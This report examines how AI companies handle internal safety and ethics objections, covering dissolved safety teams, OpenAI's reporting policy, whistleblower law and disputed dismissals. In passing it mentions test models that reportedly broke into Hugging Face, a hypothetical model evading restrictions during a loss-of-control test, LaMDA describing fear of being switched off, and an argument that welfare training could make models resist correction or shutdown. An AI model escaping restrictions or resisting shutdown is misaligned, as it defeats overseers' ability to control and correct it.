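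Staff who cannot persuade the product team can appeal to a senior manager, but they need one with enough authority and interest to hold up a colleague's launch. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president was willing to do so. The burden of proof also fell on staff who asked for caution. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He saw no proof that strong during his time there, partly because the company's data systems did not support that kind of research.

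### When developers write the plan themselves

Most of this research records what practitioners think is wrong. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Engaged AI Governance*. They studied a startup that makes training and support software for industrial sites, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer. Jarvers had previously done most of the governance work alone, interpreting the law for colleagues who were busy with other things.

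For the study, Jarvers drew 14 requirements from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner met for 90 minutes, the most time management thought it could spare. In small groups, they listed what the company already did to meet each requirement and what else it could do. All eight then ranked the resulting plans by effort and benefit.

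Some of the law's requirements matched work the developers already wanted to do. For example, the rule on keeping automatic records fitted their plan for software that would trace errors reported by customers. Other requirements needed almost no work because the product already met them. It already told users that they were dealing with AI, so the company only had to document this. But the developers saw formal risk management and detailed technical documentation as work for the benefit of auditors. They rated the documentation's value beyond compliance as "negligible".

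The workshop produced a plan for every requirement, and the officer and the chief technology officer turned these into a 12-month programme. Two participants wrote afterwards that they had begun to see regulation as a source of improvements instead of a nuisance. Although the workshop had made participants more willing to do the work, it had not given them more time for it, and seven of the eight agreed that governance still competed with product quality for time and resources.

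The study covered a single session at one small company, and the researchers followed the results for only eight weeks. The company already held certificates for security and AI management, and none of its products fell into the law's high-risk category, so it was probably more receptive than most. Participants also knew that a colleague would read their survey answers. An outside facilitator and a co-author with no ties to the company reduced the risk of bias, but Jarvers had designed the workshop and had a professional interest in its success.

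The conditions were also unusually favorable, since management had approved the exercise in advance and nobody had to oppose a launch. The study offers some evidence that developers will take on governance work if they help plan it, particularly where it improves the product. It did not test whether they would support a colleague who wanted to delay a release.

### The personal cost of raising a problem

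Ali and colleagues studied ethics staff who lacked formal authority. They called these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for each change through persuasion and personal relationships. This was difficult because teams had to meet launch dates, companies judged employees by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships on which the work depended.

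These pressures made it risky for individuals to raise concerns. An employee who spent time on an ethical problem might miss the targets that decided promotions. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, but he left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch. He would then have had to become a whistleblower, with no protection that he could see. Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. One woman of colour said that those most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves, which made it harder for them to stay silent.

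The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants declined to be recorded. These refusals fit the claim that speaking is risky. They also mean the sample may be unrepresentative, though it is hard to know in which direction, because people with grievances may have been keener to talk and those with the most to fear may have stayed away.

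Later research confirms much of this account. Practitioners interviewed in 2024 and 2025 still complained that product schedules left too little time for proper testing, and that leaders resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. But ethics work now depends less on individual campaigners, because more companies have created permanent roles and written procedures. Employers that include documentation in performance targets also reduce the conflict between doing the work and getting promoted.

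Later studies provide less evidence on personal risk. The review by Deng and colleagues covers insecure jobs and burnout, which are serious but differ from punishment for speaking up. It also cites two 2024 studies that call for a way for staff to raise concerns outside the company when internal routes fail. Little is still known about whether the new roles protect the people who hold them, and a permanent role offers little protection if the company can abolish the whole team.

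### Teams that companies closed, merged or split

Reorganisations were routine for many of Ali's interviewees. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier colleagues had tried. Larger reorganisations have removed whole teams.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers, philosophers and other staff in 2020. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the company reduced it to about seven people in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts. In a recorded meeting after the first reduction, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but said the team was evolving and more of its work would take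 place inside product teams.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company. It said that over six years it had added staff working on responsible AI in that office and in the product teams. Former members of the closed team replied that product designers often did not know how to apply the office's principles, and that the team's job had been to show them how.

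One of the team's last projects suggests that a central team may have little power to enforce its recommendations. Its researchers tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that it could closely imitate an artist's work if a user typed the artist's name and a medium such as painting. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for the artists' own work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes.

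Research on product ethics staff applies only loosely to two teams that OpenAI closed in 2024, which worked mainly on the dangers of very advanced AI. The Superalignment team studied how to control AI more capable than people. The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported one former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment, resigned that year and has accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

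In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and given the members other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). In July, it merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year. None of these reports establishes that the departures were protests.

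The most disputed change is to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it, and told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people now lead the work on different dangers, and the dispute is over whether they still form a team. The previous leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on self-improving AI after about five months in the post.

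### Should ethics staff work inside product teams?

Companies have a reasonable case for spreading ethics staff across product teams. A central group can end up filing warnings without acting on them, TNW notes, and its members may know less about a model than the engineers who build it. A small group also cannot examine everything a large company makes. A director at one technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the company's fairness team because each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said ethical issues rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias.

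Research partly supports the companies' case. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined a project early, which is easier for someone who already works there. Central teams can also be little known within their companies. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their employer, and only one of the six who replied had. Deng and colleagues recommend building responsible AI work into ordinary product reviews and launch decisions, so that teams cannot easily drop it when they run short of time.

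Critics object that this arrangement makes staff less independent. An ethics specialist inside a product team may report to the manager whose launch they want to delay, and that manager may also decide their pay and promotion. Specialists in separate teams may each see a small problem without anyone noticing that the problems are connected. Outsiders also lose a named group to hold responsible for a decision. At Microsoft, critics can cite Montgomery's own explanation, which was about speed, but this doesn't prove that the change did harm, because a structure adopted for a bad reason can still be a good one.

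The disagreement is partly about authority, which a company can grant or withhold under either structure. Microsoft's central team could write a memo about Bing Image Creator but could not make anyone adopt its proposals. A specialist inside a product team could be more effective if they reported to someone outside it and had a formal right to delay a launch. Moving specialists into product teams does not by itself provide either. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies name the people responsible for ethical outcomes, give them dedicated staff, and define how they can escalate a concern.

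To decide between the two arrangements, researchers would need records from before and after a reorganisation. The most useful would show how early staff joined each project, what they recommended, what the product team changed, and which harms appeared after launch. Counting objections would not be enough, because a fall could mean either that teams were fixing problems sooner or that staff had become afraid to speak. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said that clients had failed to implement some of their recommendations. Such figures also need context, because even a good organisation will sometimes reject bad advice.

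A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because companies often reorganise at the same time as they speed up their launches, as Microsoft did in 2022. A company could get a fairer test by moving ethics staff into some product teams several months before others and comparing similar products over that period. It would have to give the staff the same authority in both groups, or it could not tell whether their location or their authority had made the difference.

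## Reporting channels and legal protection for employees

A tester or ethics specialist who cannot persuade the product team can take the concern to someone else. The risk to the employee depends on who receives the report and what it is about. Some reports are *protected disclosures*, which employers cannot legally punish employees for making. Such punishment is called *retaliation* and includes dismissal, demotion and quiet exclusion from projects. AI employees have more formal reporting channels than they had in early 2024, and California now protects some of them when they warn of a possible catastrophe that involves no lawbreaking. Employees who go to the press or whose concern is purely ethical still have very little protection.

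### Reporting a concern inside OpenAI

OpenAI published the current version of its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026. The policy covers employees, interns and outside workers, and divides their reports into two kinds (OpenAI, 2026). *Misconduct* means breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of OpenAI's rules on AI. An *AI safety concern* is any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in the launch process and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct but only reviews safety concerns.

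OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary conversation with managers and colleagues, because judging them often takes a lot of technical context. Managers must listen, take the concern seriously and promptly pass it on. They do not have to agree with it, and they may also decide the employee's next promotion. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 Democratic members of Congress about one such conversation. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, models under test broke into Hugging Face. These employees had already reached people with the power to act, so a better reporting channel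 might not have helped them.

An employee who is uncomfortable with this route, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team at any time. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and appoints an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or the lawyers who work with Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved, and agrees the outcome with an appropriate manager. Except in unusual circumstances, the employee hears back within 30 days.

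When an employee raises a safety concern, Compliance consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If they did, the matter can end there. If not, Compliance can take it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and sets no deadline for it. The lighter procedure makes some sense, because a company that investigated every lost argument about safety would struggle to decide anything. But it does little for a tester who believes that well-informed executives accepted too much risk, because Compliance could correctly find that the right people had decided.

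Employees can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI opened in April 2024. The compliance team runs it, so anonymous and signed reports reach the same team. Its staff can exchange messages with the employee without learning their identity, and OpenAI says it cannot access the technical data that would reveal it. The content of a report may still identify its author, particularly if only a few people worked on the test it describes. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the previous version, prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. The main text of the 2026 version omits that prohibition and states, more vaguely, that OpenAI respects requests for anonymity.

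The policy gives employees no direct route to the board. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee if allegations of misconduct are serious enough. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that "certain issues" may go to the committee. Neither document names a type of report that must go there.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI employees, had sent OpenAI criticisms of its 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. It also found that the policy includes no right of appeal and no wording that makes the promise against retaliation binding beyond what the law already requires. This matters because most US employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason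 the law does not forbid.

AIWI warns staff that more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases brought under federal whistleblower laws involve people who had reported internally. This is good evidence that employees who keep a complaint inside the company can still face retaliation. But most people with a complaint probably try their employer first, so the figure does little to show that going outside is safer.

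### Taking a concern to the government or the press

OpenAI tells its staff that they may report to any outside authority without notifying the company. Its policy lists several federal agencies, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. But an employee could make a fully protected report that no authority has the power to act on. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's AI safety law, points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

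States have begun to prepare for such reports. Ganz and Koch noted in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the California attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert. In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. Her alert did not concern a particular company, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). She will also be able to sue developers under New York's AI safety law from 1 January 2027.

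Going to the press is much riskier. OpenAI allows employees to raise concerns, but its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. It cites the importance of its technology to national security. Its policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

The distinction is reasonable in principle, because an engineer can warn that a company rushed a test without publishing the model's weights, but it is harder to apply in practice. The evidence for such a warning consists of confidential schedules, scores and internal messages, and a warning without evidence is easy to deny. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of law. It does not cover a conversation with a reporter. The limits are also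 not always clear to both sides. When OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026, it cited mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers told Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that it was punishing them for being outspoken about safety.

Many insiders speak to journalists anonymously instead. AIWI counted 16 such cases at AI and large technology companies between March 2025 and February 2026, using public sources and without asking the companies to confirm them. One case was a report that OpenAI's security team searched for leakers by giving a version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, and using it to work out which employees could have known what appeared in the news.

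### What the other companies have published

Anthropic has published rules for reporting one type of concern, suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, staff could report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer could go to members of the board. AIWI reports that Anthropic later released a separate policy on such breaches. For other concerns, outsiders have to rely on the company's own account. In its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of the campaign group's survey of AI companies, Anthropic said that it had a whistleblowing policy but did not make it public.

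Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy for AI staff when AIWI checked in January 2026. Google, Meta and Microsoft have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and direct employees to hotlines. US law also requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. Microsoft's February 2025 framework for frontier models also lets staff use existing channels to raise concerns about the framework itself. None of these sources gives as detailed a public account as OpenAI's of what happens when an employee reports that a model is unsafe.

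An unpublished policy could be better than OpenAI's, although AIWI thinks this is unlikely. Publishing a policy lets job applicants compare employers and lets outsiders point out gaps, as AIWI did. It may also help staff, since AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy.

### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI was the first of these companies to publish its policy, in October 2024, after a dispute over how it treated departing staff. It had asked them to sign a lifelong *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

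Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. His equity was worth about $2 million, which AIWI puts at 85% of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains why such a threat is so effective at AI companies. Equity makes up much of an employee's pay, but a private company's shares are hard to sell, so staff often depend on sales that the company organises. OpenAI backed down after press coverage in May 2024. According to an online post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have been released without announcing it.

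In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

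1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
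4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The companies have gone furthest on non-disparagement. OpenAI stopped enforcing its agreements against most former staff, and Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy that no such clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. The companies have met about half of the demand for anonymous reporting. OpenAI has an anonymous line, and California now requires large developers to provide one. But reports to OpenAI's line go to its own Compliance team, and no independent organisation is involved. OpenAI also opened the line two months before the letter, so the letter did not prompt it.

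Progress on open criticism is hard to measure. OpenAI encourages debate among staff and accepts reports to the authorities, but it does not say when public criticism reveals a secret. None of the five companies has publicly accepted the last demand. OpenAI treats giving confidential information to the press as misconduct even if every other route has failed, except where European law gives its staff there a limited right to do so.

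A company can fairly object to that last demand, because an employee would decide alone that the other processes had failed, and might be wrong, and a disclosure about a model's dangerous abilities cannot be taken back. The signatories answered that employees may be the only people able to warn the public. A regulator with the expertise and power to judge such reports would weaken the case for going to the press, but AI employees did not have one in 2024.

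Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked OpenAI for details of its whistleblower protections to judge whether the federal government needed to intervene. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped persuade employees and lawmakers that AI needed its own whistleblower law.

### What California protects

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of law, either to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. It does not protect contractors, or employees who report dangers that break no law.

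SB 53, the AI safety law that since January 2026 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks, extends this protection in two ways. It makes it illegal for them to break a framework or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so the general rule now protects any employee who reports either. It also protects a smaller group, "covered employees", who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

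Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that injures someone. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but it could be read to cover only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, who often do safety testing, although San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts had included them.

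A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. If a criminal directs a model to attack a power grid, the attack falls outside this definition however much damage it does, because a person was in charge. Yet such misuse was one of the main reasons for restricting access to Mythos Preview. Hundreds of deaths might not count either, if they happened at different times and in different ways.

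Employees need reasonable cause to believe in the danger, but they do not have to be right about it. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include reporters or campaign groups, and the Institute doubts whether members of Congress count as a federal authority.

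SB 53, as published by FindLaw, also requires large developers to have a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, although OpenAI may provide them in practice. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Companies can still try to identify who made an anonymous report.

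The burden-of-proof rule is the most useful provision for an employee who goes to court. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can also temporarily halt the retaliation and award legal fees. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a large developer, defined by the law as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

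### Other states, the European Union and Congress

Illinois followed when its governor signed a law on large AI developers on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that the Illinois bill, like California's law, requires developers to tell covered employees their rights and give them an anonymous internal channel. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than either in one respect, because it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the danger is not catastrophic. It also covers contractors.

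In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff, if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees can also go straight to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run a secure reporting tool for this since November 2025. If an employer later punishes someone who made a report, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

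European law is also the only law discussed here that expressly protects some disclosures to the public. According to OpenAI's policy, European staff may go to the media if they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. They may also do so if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or lead someone to destroy the evidence. These conditions resemble the last demand of the Right to Warn letter, but the protection applies only if the concern involves a breach of EU law.

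The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI employees. On 15 May 2025, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which went to the Senate committee on health, education and labour. It would protect current and former employees and contractors. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

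The Great American AI Act, a rival bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws. It would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect laws such as SB 53 most. If the suspension reached SB 53's whistleblower section, Californian employees would lose the right to warn of a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken.

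Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's bill but think it leaves three gaps. It would make secrecy agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers but would not punish companies for imposing them, and many employees stay silent because they do not know these agreements have no force. US financial regulators already have a rule against imposing such agreements, and one company paid an $18 million penalty for breaking it. The bill also omits unpaid outside researchers who test models, and it does not state clearly whether taking back someone's equity counts as retaliation. Koch runs AIWI and so campaigns for stronger protection, but anyone can check these points against the bill's text.

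### A safety test cut short

Suppose a tester works for a large AI developer in San Francisco. The team planned to spend three weeks testing whether a new model can escape human control. After four days, a manager ends the test to keep the launch date, and the tester believes this is dangerous.

The tester is safest if the company's published framework requires the full test. Ending the test early would then breach the framework, and therefore the law, and any employee could report this to a manager, Compliance or the attorney general. The tester has to check the right document, which at OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework. If the company later publishes a report falsely claiming that it completed the test, that claim could be a separate breach.

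More often, a framework leaves the length of a test to the company's judgement. The tester then has to rely on the protection for reporting catastrophic risks. A person who tests for loss of control is very likely a covered employee, but also needs reasonable cause to believe that a specific and substantial danger exists. A shortened test mainly leaves a gap in the evidence, so a tester who saw the model get around its restrictions on the third day has a much stronger case than one who knows only that the test was cut short.

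Now suppose the test measured instead whether the model encourages lonely users to depend on it. This may harm a great many people, but it breaks no law and does not fit the definition of a catastrophic risk. California's whistleblower laws would not protect the tester, even for only telling a manager. At OpenAI, the report would count as an AI safety concern, and the company promises not to retaliate. If it retaliated anyway, the tester would have to persuade a court that the promise was binding.

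| Who receives the report | The shortened test breaches the framework required by law | No breach, but a reasonable fear of catastrophe | An ethical concern only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or Compliance, by name or anonymously | Protects any employee | Protects covered employees | Company policy only |
| California attorney general | Protects any employee | Protects covered employees | Company policy, if it covers outside reports |
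| Journalist or campaign group | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

Whether the tester's ethical concern is protected depends on where the tester works. In New York, the report might qualify if the dependence posed a substantial and specific danger to public health. In Ireland, according to OpenAI's policy, protected reports can concern actions that endanger health or safety. Neither rule would obviously apply if the tester objected instead to a lawful military contract or to a model that imitates living artists.

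AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they escalate anything serious. As the example shows, a small change in the facts or the wording can decide whether the law applies. But legal advice and reporting channels both take time. OpenAI aims to update an employee within 30 days of a misconduct report, but it released Astra two days after classing it as Critical. A court can order a company to stop punishing the tester, but California's whistleblower law doesn't let the tester delay the launch while someone investigates the report.

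## What happens to employees who object

Google and OpenAI have dismissed several employees who had objected to a product, a research decision or the treatment of a model. The companies cited breaches of confidentiality, other misconduct or, in one case, a resignation that the employee says she never gave. They did not cite the objection as the reason in any of these cases. Outsiders rarely see the documents that would settle such a dispute, but the company's and the employee's accounts usually partly agree, and outsiders can often find out what later happened to the product or policy.

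### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team. In 2020 they and five other researchers wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues).

Bender and colleagues argued that developers should weigh the drawbacks of a bigger model before building it. Training used a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change were often the least likely to benefit from the models. More text also didn't mean more representative text. OpenAI had trained its GPT-2 model on web pages that Reddit users linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. The makers of another dataset had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscenities, which also removed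 pages where gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives. Such gaps are hard to find once a dataset is too large to document.

A language model learns which words tend to follow which. The paper argues that it therefore strings words together by probability without understanding them, which is why the title uses "stochastic", meaning governed by chance. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust text that nobody takes responsibility for. This description fits current models less well, since they have produced new results in mathematics, but the arguments about data and cost do not depend on it.

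Google required staff to get approval before submitting research for publication. According to an email from Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, the authors shared the paper one day before the conference deadline instead of the required two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. The reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. In November 2020 a vice-president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

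Gebru asked Google who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. She wrote that if Google refused to tell her, she would work out a leaving date. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, because parts of the group email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

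Dean's criticism had some substance. In 2021 he and other Google researchers calculated that an emissions estimate cited in the paper was 88 times too high. But authors can correct such a number in revision, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature reviews. If that was normal practice, Google applied an unusual standard to a paper that criticised a technology it was building.

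Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Axios had reported that she was using a script to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Both descriptions may refer to the same act. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

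Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter in Gebru's support. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that her departure had led some staff to doubt their place at Google. The company promised new procedures for sensitive departures and tied senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals. The paper came out with Gebru's name and a thinly disguised version of Mitchell's, "Shmargaret Shmitchell". It included a note that an employer had made some of the seven authors remove their names. Google changed how it handled staff more than it changed its plans for language models, and it kept building larger ones.

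### Blake Lemoine and the moral status of models

In autumn 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing whether a conversational model called LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. After long conversations with it about religion and personhood, he came to believe that it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?", which was mostly an interview in which the model's answers described a fear of being switched off.

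Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president, and Jen Gennai, who later oversaw the disputed Bard review, looked into the claim and rejected it. Google said a team including ethicists and technologists had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it, but did not publish the assessment. It also said LaMDA tended to follow leading questions. The interview supports this, because Lemoine told the model near the start that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. He and a colleague had also assembled the text from several conversations and edited their own questions.

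Because training shapes what a model outputs about itself, the interview could neither support nor refute Lemoine's conclusion. Lemoine said he based his belief on his religious convictions, not on a scientific test.

After executives rejected his claim, Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to a congressional aide about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and gave his story to The Washington Post. Google put him on paid leave in June 2022 and dismissed him in July for persistently breaking employment and data security rules. It said it had reviewed LaMDA 11 times. Lemoine did not deny publishing his interview with LaMDA, but he described this as sharing a discussion he had had with a co-worker. His case therefore has stronger evidence of rule-breaking than any of the other dismissals, but weaker evidence for the objection itself. Google did not change how it treated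 LaMDA in response, and it used a version of the model in the first release of Bard.

The question has since become a normal subject of company policy. Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025 and later let some of them end abusive conversations. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reported that the company would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The ban covers extreme cases and exempts research, dark fiction and ordinary frustration. Anthropic justifies it as a precaution that inconveniences users very little but would matter a great deal if its models could suffer.

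Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI models are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control. This second argument could be right even if models do have experiences, and it is easier to test than the first. A developer could train two otherwise identical models, only one of them on material about its own welfare, and compare how often each resists correction or shutdown. The argument is weaker against a rule about users' behaviour, which a company can enforce without telling the model anything.

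Anthropic now employs people to study the concern Lemoine raised, whereas an employee who raised it at Microsoft would be contradicting the public position of the head of its AI division. Whistleblower laws would not cover the concern at either company.

### The dispute over erotica in ChatGPT

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led OpenAI's product policy team, opposed the plan. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, she also raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation. She argued her case to colleagues, the ordinary channel for someone of her rank.

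OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, and told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", as KFGO, an American radio station, also reported.

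No public evidence shows which account is true. OpenAI would have good reason to keep even a well-founded discrimination complaint private, because the details could identify and harm the person who made it. The timing looks suspicious but is weak evidence of retaliation, because Beiermeister's job was to object to risky product plans and almost any dismissal would have come soon after an objection.

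OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside specialists, in October 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council's members had unanimously warned against the feature at a meeting in January. They feared that children would get access to it and that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Journal also reported that the company's age-estimation software had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults.

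OpenAI postponed the launch more than once. In late March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely, after concerns from staff and investors. OpenAI had adopted something close to Beiermeister's position less than three months after dismissing her. Specialists chosen by OpenAI reached a similar view, which shows that her objection was reasonable, though not that the allegation against her was false. Her part in the outcome is unclear, since the advisers, the investors and the unreliable age checks all gave OpenAI reasons to stop.

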